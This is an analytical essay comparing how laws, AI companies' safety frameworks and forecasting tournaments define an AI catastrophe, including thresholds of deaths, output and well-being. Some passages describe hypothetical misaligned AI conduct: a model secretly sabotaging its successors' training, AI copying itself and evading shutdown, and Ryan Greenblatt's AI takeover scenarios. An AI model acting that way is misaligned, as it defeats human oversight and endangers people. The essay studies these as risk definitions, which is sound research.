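A company's lawyer can much more easily predict which deaths California's statute covers than what a European regulator will consider a significant negative effect on society. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, complain that people often treat systemic risk as something they will know when they see it, which gives companies and regulators little practical guidance. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI models*, finds that the EU definition, which uses the overlapping terms "high-impact" and "significant impact", supports two interpretations and could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

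More precise wording may not be enough. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem", in which engineers, social scientists and lawyers can each model systemic risks by sound methods but get incompatible results, and regulators have no principled way to choose between them. They also cite Griffin, who argues that turning broad, value-laden concepts into concrete measures always involves moral choices and struggles for power.

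The definition is too narrow in one respect. In finance, where the term became established, a systemic risk is the danger that a whole system breaks down, usually because its parts are connected. The Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see no clear reason why mass discrimination or false information should be systemic only when a leading model causes it. The standard also rises as models improve. Suppose a leading model in 2026 can help someone make a nerve agent. If better models have overtaken it by 2028, then on a literal reading its danger no longer comes from a high-impact capability, even though it can still give the same help.

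The Act does set one numerical threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies can use this threshold to work out whether they have duties, but as Carey observes, they can't learn from it which harms the law is meant to prevent.

The usual objection to listing known harms is that the list will miss new ones. ChatGPT appeared more than a year after the Commission first proposed the Act, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Carey criticises the vagueness but accepts that rigid rules make it harder for regulators to adapt, and gives an example from fishing. The Union wrote into law precise rules on the mesh of nets so that small fish could escape, but scientists later questioned the practice because catching the largest fish removed the stock most likely to produce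 large offspring.

This reply is convincing when the law requires companies to look for dangers. A company that interprets "society as a whole" too broadly will investigate a few risks unnecessarily, which is much less harmful than overlooking a coup. The reply is weaker when a regulator wants to fine a company or take a model off the market, because people should be able to tell beforehand what the law forbids. The definition is also too vague for forecasters' probabilities to be comparable.

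### A value that is law is still a value

A defender of the European approach could say that its most evaluative term, fundamental rights, is not really open to moral dispute. The Act ties the term to the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the Union's bill of rights, which has been legally binding since 2009. Whether an AI system infringes a right is then a question of law, not of personal ethics.

European lawyers can largely say what the EU's definition covers without accepting the values behind it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a Catholic expert on rabbinical law, who can tell a Jewish friend what that law requires without accepting any of it. Similarly, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on who inside a company should answer for systemic risk, interprets the Code through its ordinary meaning, the surrounding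 text and related law, and its purpose, which doesn't require a theory of justice.

But legal method doesn't remove moral judgement where rights conflict. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes fundamental rights as both legal constructs and political values, and calls balancing them against society's needs a complex task. Under the Act's rules on live facial recognition, for example, police who want to scan a public place for an abducted child must normally persuade a judge or an independent authority that the scan is necessary and proportionate. The judge or authority must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the scan, and how the scan would affect everyone's rights. Two judges might agree that the scan has a 20 percent chance of finding the child and will capture 200,000 faces, and still disagree about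 whether to allow it, because the law doesn't specify how much weight to give each factor.

Some of the Charter's contents are contested as well. It forbids the death penalty and human reproductive cloning, and it guarantees paid annual leave. Many informed people support capital punishment, and some libertarians deny that anyone has a right to a paid holiday. Even member states had reservations. Poland and Britain negotiated a protocol on how the Charter would apply to them.

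An institution settles a value when it adopts that value and has the authority to do so. The people under that authority must then act on the value whether or not they share it. A value is uncontested if hardly any informed, reasonable person rejects it. The ban on slavery is both settled and uncontested. The ban on executions is settled in the European Union, but Japan and Texas have settled the question the other way, so the fact that a value is settled doesn't show that it is uncontested.

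Settlement is still useful because it lets a regulator replace the question "does this violate people's rights?" with "would the Court of Justice find that it does?", which people with opposed moral views can try to answer together. EM-DAT, the disaster database, does something similar when it relies on a government's declaration of emergency. The moral dispute then moves to whether the court's verdict is the right thing to measure. A company that sells AI in Europe has to accept the verdict for legal purposes, but a philosopher in Delhi ranking the world's dangers has no legal reason to accept it.

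Europe's governments could also amend the Charter if they all agreed, and so could a regime that had captured all of them. The regime's rule might then infringe no right left in the Charter. Anyone who still called the regime a catastrophe would be relying on a value that didn't come from the Charter.

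## The AI companies' own policies: severe harm and catastrophic risk

AI companies began writing their own definitions of catastrophe before California or the European Union passed a law on the subject. No court has to approve these definitions, and a company can revise its own at any time, so they give some idea of which dangers each company puts first.

In September 2023 Anthropic described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. OpenAI's first policy, three months later, used the same dollar figure but referred only to death or severe harm to "many individuals". OpenAI has since changed "many" to "thousands", while Anthropic has dropped its figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning". Google's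 *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses the term "severe harm" throughout without defining it.

| Document | Term | Meaning | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | severe harm | death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI |
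| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | systemic risk | includes more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | catastrophic risk | the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems | chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage their users, automated research |
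| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | severe harm | no definition | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) |

The glossary in Google's document defines the main thresholds in terms of "severe harm", which it leaves undefined. A model reaches a "critical capability level" when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and a lower "tracked capability level" when it could pose a heightened risk of harm that is significant but not severe. These definitions don't settle whether an attack that kills 500 people would be severe or only significant. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

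OpenAI's governance framework differs slightly from the California statute it is meant to satisfy. The statute's threshold counts people killed or seriously injured, but OpenAI's figure refers only to "fatalities", so an incident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would meet the legal threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI also says that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, and gives the figure only as one kind of risk within its own definition.

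### What the number decides

Companies use these policies mainly before they release a model, when there are no casualties to count. OpenAI uses its figure of thousands of deaths to help choose which of a model's abilities to watch. For each one, the company describes what a dangerous model could do, and its staff test new models against that description.

OpenAI had to apply one of these descriptions in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. Testers can investigate both abilities without estimating how many people an attack would kill. After this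 finding and the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI made the moral choice earlier, when it decided how much damage was enough to make an ability worth tracking. It plans to rewrite the framework, most of which dates from 2023, as models approach the dangers it imagined then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes OpenAI has described concern safeguards, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assesses models in the same three categories.

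### Persuasion, off one list and onto another

OpenAI's first framework also tracked persuasion. The highest risk level in that category described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that much of the problem needs society-wide solutions and that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. It still banned using its products for political campaigning and investigated covert influence operations. That September, Google added harmful manipulation to its own list of risks.

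In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument unconvincing because a danger that calls for a response from society can also call for one from the company. Lack of severity is also a weak reason to exclude extreme persuasion, since a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could recruit people for a massacre.

The threshold matters more in less extreme cases. Suppose a model changes the result of a close national election by changing 200,000 votes. Nobody dies, and economists can't agree on whether the new government has made the country richer or poorer. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will think the country has suffered an enormous loss, while someone who values elections only for the policies they produce will wait to see what the winner does. People who apply a threshold of deaths and dollars follow the second view without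 having to say so.

Google avoids the choice by leaving "harm" undefined. A model meets its threshold if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company can decide later whether a stolen election is itself the harm or only a possible cause of other harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

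OpenAI has put harmful manipulation, including election interference, back in its governance framework because the European code requires companies to assess it. It has not yet estimated the probability and severity of harm from manipulation, though it has for the other three categories. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release suits this problem better than testing it beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which depend on who uses a model and how. But monitors might notice a single very persuasive conversation with a general or a bank's chief executive only after the damage was done.

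### Which harms are worth tracking

OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if the danger it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI says it based partly on a framework from Meta:

- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could reach the threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars;
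- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Whether a danger can be measured is unrelated to how bad it is. Nuclear weapons can kill thousands of people, but OpenAI moved them from its tracked list to a list of subjects for research, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Requiring measurability is sensible because a testing programme needs dangers it can test for, but it means that the tracked list is not OpenAI's ranking of the worst things AI could do.

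Requiring that a danger be new means choosing a baseline to compare it with, a problem that California's phrase "materially contribute" also raises. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023. The advantage of a fixed date is that it counts danger that builds up over many releases. If companies compared each model with last year's, each might seem to add only a little danger, even though the total could become very large.

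The last criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and reparable, so a slow harm can still meet it if nobody can feasibly repair the damage. There is a good case for this exclusion, because when a harm builds up over years and can be undone, people have time to notice it, complain, sue and pass laws. A company with a limited safety staff can reasonably concentrate on the dangers that would leave no such time.

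But a harm that a society can repair can still be irreparable for the people who suffer it. If a model's faulty medical advice kills 400 people a week, the company can correct the model and end the deaths, but it can't help those who have already died. Whether the harm counts as reparable depends on whether it is seen as a process that can be stopped or as a number of separate deaths, none of which could ever be undone.

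It is also hard to say when a gradual change becomes irremediable. If a country could take back decisions from its AI systems this year for 1 percent of national income, and the cost doubled every year, it would reach 64 percent after six years. People who care a great deal about governing themselves might still call that feasible, since countries have borne comparable costs in wars of survival, while others would have given up at 4 percent. Whether a remedy is feasible therefore depends on what people think is worth paying for. If a company waits until everyone agrees that no remedy is feasible, it will start tracking the danger too late to do much about it.

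Google recommends the same level of security for models that reach its manipulation threshold as for those that reach its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. But it argues that manipulation does harm less quickly and that society can defend itself, and it cites both as reasons against stricter measures that would greatly hinder innovation. Anthropic's policy covers some events that occur before anyone is hurt. Anthropic says that developers should show that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For example, a model could do this by secretly corrupting the training of its successors, even if nothing else seemed to go wrong at the time.

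### The six outcomes under company policy

The single attack, which kills 60 people, is far below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but just above the figure in its governance framework. It is also hard to describe as one of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, so it probably isn't a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. Google might call it either severe or significant.

California's single-incident rule excludes the 20,000 scattered deaths, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such rule, and 20,000 meets its threshold of "thousands". The deaths may still not qualify under the framework's other criteria. Bad medical advice was already common in 2021, so the danger may not be new, and it belongs to none of the three tracked categories.

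The lasting dictatorship kills few people, so it meets OpenAI's higher threshold only if its economic damage is enormous. Anthropic's policy comes closer to covering it. The policy includes automated research that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, and it recommends that developers prevent even their own chief executives from using powerful internal models to cause catastrophic harm. Its wording is still an awkward fit, because "destabilization" is an odd word for a regime whose worst feature is that it never ends. An "existential" threat ordinarily means a threat to something's existence, and the dictatorship's subjects go on existing, though many researchers use the word in a technical sense that includes permanent losses short of extinction.

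Comfortable dependence comes closest to Google's concern that AI could reduce society's ability to manage its risks. However, Google treats that loss as a route to severe harm, and the people in the story live well. Peaceful succession ends humanity's existence, but a choice that everyone makes freely is not obviously a threat. OpenAI's definition excludes the suffering artificial minds if "people" means humans. Neither Anthropic nor Google says whose harm matters, so their definitions could include these minds, but they list only dangers that AI poses to human society.

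### Plain meaning and the COVID-19 benchmark

Anthropic gives a practical reason for not using a statutory definition. It wants its policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important, and it covers legal thresholds such as California's in separate documents. Anthropic also says AI is developing too quickly to specify far in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous, so it prefers to ask developers for strong arguments that a model is safe.

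The policy sometimes gives an example instead of a number. One of its thresholds concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, defined in a footnote as weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. OpenAI similarly describes a dangerous new pathogen as comparable to those in the US government's highest-risk class, which includes smallpox and anthrax.

An example can convey scale better than a figure. Almost every adult remembers the COVID-19 pandemic, and people who disagree about why it was so bad can still agree that nobody should build a weapon that would do the same again. But the pandemic had many consequences. The World Health Organization estimated that it led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, and it also closed schools, bankrupted businesses and kept families from visiting dying relatives. One weapon might kill 3 million people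 and disrupt little else, while another might kill 300,000 and shut schools and borders for two years. To say which is comparable to COVID-19, a person must decide how much each kind of loss matters. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, a thick word leaves this kind of decision to its users.

A number is easier to check, at least after the event. If terrorists used an OpenAI model to kill 3,000 people, the attack would clearly meet the company's definition of severe harm. Whether it met Anthropic's definition would be open to argument. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two wars, which might count as destabilizing global systems, but one could reply that they were far from the worst thing that advanced AI might do.

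The number helps less before a release, because a company has to judge what a model could lead to. Experts who agree on the threshold can still disagree about whether a model that explains a difficult laboratory technique creates a plausible path to thousands of deaths. Anthropic has had similar trouble with another numerical threshold in its policy. It treats AI research as automated if, among other things, the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons likely to involve automation. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

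Relying on plain meaning therefore shows more openly that judgement is involved, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its policy. Anthropic partly acknowledges this when it observes that two developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It suggests that third parties should eventually decide whether a developer's arguments are adequate. Google's policy has the same weakness because it leaves "severe harm" undefined, and it also lacks examples that would help a reader guess what the company means.

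### Setting benefits against catastrophes

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In May 2025 the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

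The current policy also aims to ensure that Anthropic's models do the world more good than harm. Anthropic must explain in regular published risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. This weighing assumes that gains to some people can make up for losses to others, which many moral theories deny or accept only under certain conditions.

Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would kill 8 million of the world's 8 billion people. Each person's risk of dying rises by one in a million, and the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. Suppose medicines developed with the model also lower each person's risk by five in a million, which saves 40,000 lives a year. Even someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for another could accept this trade, because it lowers everyone's overall risk of dying.

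Now suppose that the medicines reach only the richest billion people, whose risk falls by 40 in a million. The model still saves 40,000 lives a year and the expected toll is still 8,000, so comparing total benefits with total harms gives the same result as before. But the other 7 billion people now bear a risk that benefits only the richest billion. Economists sometimes defend such a policy by saying that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do, but this defence is weak when the losers may be dead and so beyond compensation.

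But nobody can reject all trade-offs of this kind. Electricity grids and lorries kill some people who gain little from them, and a society that forbade every such risk would be much poorer and probably less healthy. A more moderate objection is that a catastrophe differs from ordinary accidents that kill as many people. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 8 million people has the same expected toll as 8,000 certain deaths, but many people would pay more to avoid the first because a sudden disaster does wider damage. Under the usual reading of Google's phrase "additional expected harm", the two are equally bad.

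Google also balances safety against innovation, and would accept weaker security for a model if it judged the benefits of publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) to outweigh the risks. OpenAI doesn't include benefits in its test for release, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But somebody has to decide how much is sufficient, and the value of the product probably sometimes influences that decision.

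All three companies let a rival's behaviour affect their decisions. Google reasons that its own release adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution relatively small. If the comparison with rivals is a major reason for going ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report. People who think only the final outcome matters will find such comparisons entirely proper, but those who think a company is responsible for its own actions will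 say that a competitor's recklessness doesn't excuse adding to the danger.

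## Forecasting tournaments: population, output and well-being thresholds

A company can test its models without defining "severe harm", but the organisers of a forecasting tournament need a definition of catastrophe so that they can score the forecasts afterwards. One common method takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so scores closer to zero are better. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent and Ben puts it at 20 percent. If the catastrophe happens, Ana scores -3.0 and Ben -1.6. If it doesn't, Ana scores -0.05 and Ben -0.22. But if people in 2050 can't agree whether what happened was a catastrophe, they can't agree who forecast better.

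Tournament organisers write resolution criteria, rules that a judge with no stake in the argument could apply to public records. Population, economic output and survey answers suit this purpose because statisticians already collect them. Definitions built on them are also among the most neutral proposed for very large catastrophes.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humans within a five-year period, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

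*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 2.13 percent probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38 percent to extinction from AI. The median AI expert gave 12 percent and 3 percent. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these forecasts are a poor guide to what the same people would say today.

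Having both thresholds helps show where the groups disagreed. They differed far more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether a disaster of that size would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of extinction's share of the catastrophe risk, which is about 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the experts.

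If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. For long-range questions, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

### Eight weeks of argument

The two groups had barely persuaded each other, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The eleven "concerned" participants worked on AI safety or knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. For eight weeks all 22 read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

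They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Any of three outcomes would count:

- humans go extinct;
- world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, beginning before 2100;
- the human population stays below 1 million for equally long, also beginning before 2100.

By the end, the median sceptic gave this a probability of 0.12 percent, up from 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant gave it 20 percent, down from 25 percent. The two groups had similar expectations of AI's capabilities. The sceptics put a 90 percent chance on AI outperforming humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group put 88 percent on it. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well, so they hadn't misunderstood each other. One of the most useful near-term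 questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement.

Even some of the small change in forecasts came from the definition. One concerned participant went from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, at least for a while. The definition doesn't count those futures, so the estimate fell even though the participant hadn't become more confident that people would stay in control.

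### The small print

The three outcomes contain no obvious value word, but applying them would require a judgment about cause as well as population data. AI would count as the cause if more than 80 percent of a panel believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI advances made after 2022. The panel would consist of researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, half of them working on global health and half on the long-term future. Rosenberg and colleagues don't explain the split, but they may have thought that people with different moral priorities might judge the same case differently.

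The rules also make an exception if all humans choose to become digital beings, which doesn't count as an existential catastrophe even though no biological humans would remain. This exception builds a moral judgement into the definition, and it depends on what counts as choosing. Suppose food and housing became so expensive that nearly everyone uploaded their mind to a computer because they couldn't afford to keep a body. The panel would have to decide whether these people had chosen to become digital, which a libertarian might accept and a socialist might deny.

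The peaceful succession is just as voluntary, but nobody becomes digital, so the exception doesn't apply and the outcome counts as extinction if the panel thinks AI caused it. The definition therefore treats two voluntary ends to biological humanity differently, even though many people would judge them alike.

### Permanence in a million years

The organisers had first wanted to stay closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Josh Rosenberg said they had interviewed experts but struggled to find satisfactory resolution criteria for destroyed potential or for an "unrecoverable dystopia".

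The clause they adopted makes permanence a matter of fact. Two people with complete records of the next million years would agree on whether output had stayed below $1 trillion, even if they disagreed about whether life had been a dystopia. A judge might have to wait until the year 1,002,100 to check, and nobody could observe the outcome in time to act. The clause is good enough for comparing forecasts but not for scoring them.

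The length of time does involve a moral choice. If output recovered after 900,000 years, the definition would not count the collapse, even though some 36,000 generations would have lived and died during it. It also wouldn't count a million-year collapse if output rose above the threshold for a single year in that time. This suits someone who thinks the very long future matters most, because even a delay that long is small compared with what might follow, but someone who cares mainly about people alive today would call the collapse a catastrophe within the first decade.

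The $1 trillion threshold is also more demanding than it looks, because world output was about $100 trillion in 2022 and would have to fall by about 99 percent. One sceptic cut a forecast from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, partly after working out that such a fall implied the deaths of at least 85 percent of the population. If 1.2 billion people survived, annual output would be at most about $830 per person.

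Economic historians roughly estimate that world output was below $1 trillion in today's money until some time in the eighteenth century. If AI permanently returned the world to the economy of 1600, the result would be classed with extinction under the definition, even if half a billion people lived full lives in every generation. People who see the point of history as growth and discovery may accept that, but someone who thinks a farming village can contain everything that makes life worth living has no reason to.

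### Takeover with a growing economy

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection in a comment on the institute's summary of the study. He thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. If AIs seized control, he expected the economy to grow enormously and those in power to keep some humans around, so neither output nor population would fall below its threshold.

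Greenblatt described several takeovers that would not meet the definition. In one, AIs kill billions of people but leave a large number alive. In another, they gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. In a third, they kill all but a few hundred thousand people, freeze some of the survivors and later restore the human population. More than 99.9 percent of the people alive at the start would die, but the collapse wouldn't last a million years.

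Rosenberg answered that the study's concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them. The concerned group's forecasts seemed to support this, although the group was small and the organisers had not picked it at random. Greenblatt's "quarter" is one person's estimate. Rosenberg welcomed the examples and said future questions might cover whether AIs controlled resources and power. Greenblatt replied that the wording would also have to exclude AIs that people had deliberately put in charge and would not regret appointing.

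Greenblatt conceded that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful takeovers are, because everyone now alive could still live a full life with plenty of resources. The organisers couldn't fix the gap just by adding these cases, because they would then have to assume that losing control is a disaster in itself, which many people deny.

A technical choice about what to count as output could have had much the same effect. In a separate question about economic growth, the study excluded production by AI that humans don't control, but the definition of existential catastrophe doesn't exclude it. If it did, some of Greenblatt's takeovers might have counted, since humans could control very little output while the AI economy grew rapidly.

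### What brought the forecasts together

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a human population below half its 2023 level, or well-being below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic put the probability of at least one of these occurring in the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 40 percent. Their earlier forecasts were 0.12 and 20 percent, so the two groups seem closer here, and their disagreement may have been mostly about a definition.

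But the organisers had changed the deadline as well as the definition. The study's other questions help to separate the two.

| Outcome caused by AI | Period | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| extinction or million-year collapse | by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| more than 60 percent of humans die within five years | by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| the wider set | by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
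| the wider set | next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Widening the definition reduced the disagreement more than extending the deadline did when disagreement is measured as a ratio, but not when it is measured in percentage points. The concerned group's forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 167 times the sceptics'. With the wider set of outcomes and the same deadline, it was less than five times as high, and extending the deadline to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. In percentage points, the wider definition increased the gap from 20 to 27, and it fell to 10 only with the longer deadline. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care more about percentage points, because the expected damage is proportional to the probability.

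The two groups also expect different outcomes, even though their totals are similar. By 2100, the sceptics' medians for the separate outcomes add up to about 7.6 percent, of which 6.5 points come from low well-being and less than 0.1 from extinction. The concerned group's medians are 15.5 percent for extinction and 3 percent for low well-being. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than a century of low well-being won't see much agreement between the groups.

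80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which introduced an interview about this research, describes a "real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe required the deaths of a tenth of humanity within five years. In the 2024 article, the word also covers a world in which nobody dies early but people are dissatisfied with their lives.

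### Happiness out of ten

Because so much of the sceptics' total depends on well-being, the study's measure of it matters. The score comes from surveys in which people rate their own lives from 0 to 10. Researchers average the answers within each country, and the study used the median country's average. For 2020 to 2022, the median country was Bolivia, at 5.684.

The median of the country averages ignores population, so India counts for no more than Iceland. The ranking covers about 140 countries, and nearly 70 in the lower half could drop to zero without changing the median. The averages also hide differences within countries. A country where half the people answer 9 and half answer 1 has the same average as one where everybody answers 5. A utilitarian who accepts the scale might not mind, but someone who gives priority to the worst off would judge the two countries very differently.

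It is also debatable whether a low score should count as a catastrophe. India's average in the World Happiness Report for 2023 was just above 4, yet few people would say that 1.4 billion Indians were close to a catastrophe comparable to the loss of half of humanity. A fall from 5.7 to below 4 might still be a disaster for those who lived through it, but that would be because of the decline, and the threshold specifies only the level.

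People also adapt to changes in their circumstances. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* puts the world's average well-being score at 5.44 in 2025, barely changed in over a decade. Its forecasters noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had little effect on the score. They expected it to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, even if rapid AI progress made people much richer and healthier.

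Well-being scores could therefore stay above the threshold under a lasting dictatorship. A global surveillance state is the study's example of how AI might push well-being below 4, but people who have never known anything else may rate their lives at 6. Saudi Arabia, where citizens can't vote out their rulers, scored above 6 in the 2023 report. Anyone who treats the score as decisive assumes that a life goes well if the person living it is satisfied. Many philosophers reject that assumption, partly because oppressed people often learn to want less.

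### Current questions

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey questions still rest mainly on measured quantities. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey held in May and June, counts an event as a global catastrophe if more than a tenth of the people alive on some date are dead five years later. The median expert gives such an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 10 percent if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and 2 percent if it is slow. The threshold is nearly the same as in 2022, so readers can compare these forecasts with the AI experts' earlier 12 percent, though the people and the conditions have changed.

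The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters. The single attack would probably qualify, but the 20,000 scattered deaths might not, because it isn't clear that they amount to one event.

*New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a survey of 272 experts that used the same sum of money but a very different number of deaths. It defined a catastrophic outcome as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The last phrase could cover a dictatorship or comfortable dependence on AI, but each expert had to decide which impacts were large enough to count, so this criterion lacks the neutrality of the numerical thresholds.

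LEAP instead covers dictatorship by having forecasters predict how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index will classify as authoritarian. At present there are two, China and Russia. The median expert gives about a 25 percent chance that there will be at least four by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The forecasters can leave the definition of democracy to the index's compilers. The question doesn't cover whether a dictatorship would be permanent, but it shows that forecasters can make predictions about dictatorship without relying on a death toll.

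Experts can also judge whether an outcome has happened, but forecasts of their votes are easy to misread. To estimate how likely rapid progress was, the institute asked participants what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that it had happened. The average expert expected 23 percent. *Introducing LEAP* first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. An expected vote share differs from a probability, since participants who all expect 23 in 100 panel members to vote "rapid" would all expect that side to lose.

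On the forecasting site Metaculus, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. Users' combined forecast was 35 percent in October 2024. A related question asked whether the human population would fall by at least 10 percent in any five-year period before 2100. LEAP's similar definition, read literally, includes the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year anyway, so a disaster would need to add only about 500 million to reach the threshold. The Metaculus question counts the net fall in population, and about 130 million people are born each year. If births continued at that rate, a disaster would have to kill more than 1.1 billion people.

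### Asking about several thresholds at once

Researchers can avoid relying on a single death-toll threshold by asking forecasters about several. Suppose Ana assigns a probability of 12 percent to an AI disaster that kills at least a million people, 3 percent to one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and 0.1 percent to one that causes human extinction. Ben assigns 6, 3 and 1 percent. Ana would look twice as worried as Ben if researchers asked only about a million deaths, but Ben would look ten times as worried as Ana if they asked only about extinction. The two would appear to agree if researchers asked only about the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

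With all three answers, readers can apply their own values, and the forecasters don't have to settle whose values are right. Someone who adds up deaths can count each disaster at the minimum for its size, which gives about 31 million expected deaths for Ana and about 96 million for Ben. Someone who gives great weight to future generations can focus on extinction, and someone who thinks every mass killing is intolerable can look at the 12 and 6 percent figures.

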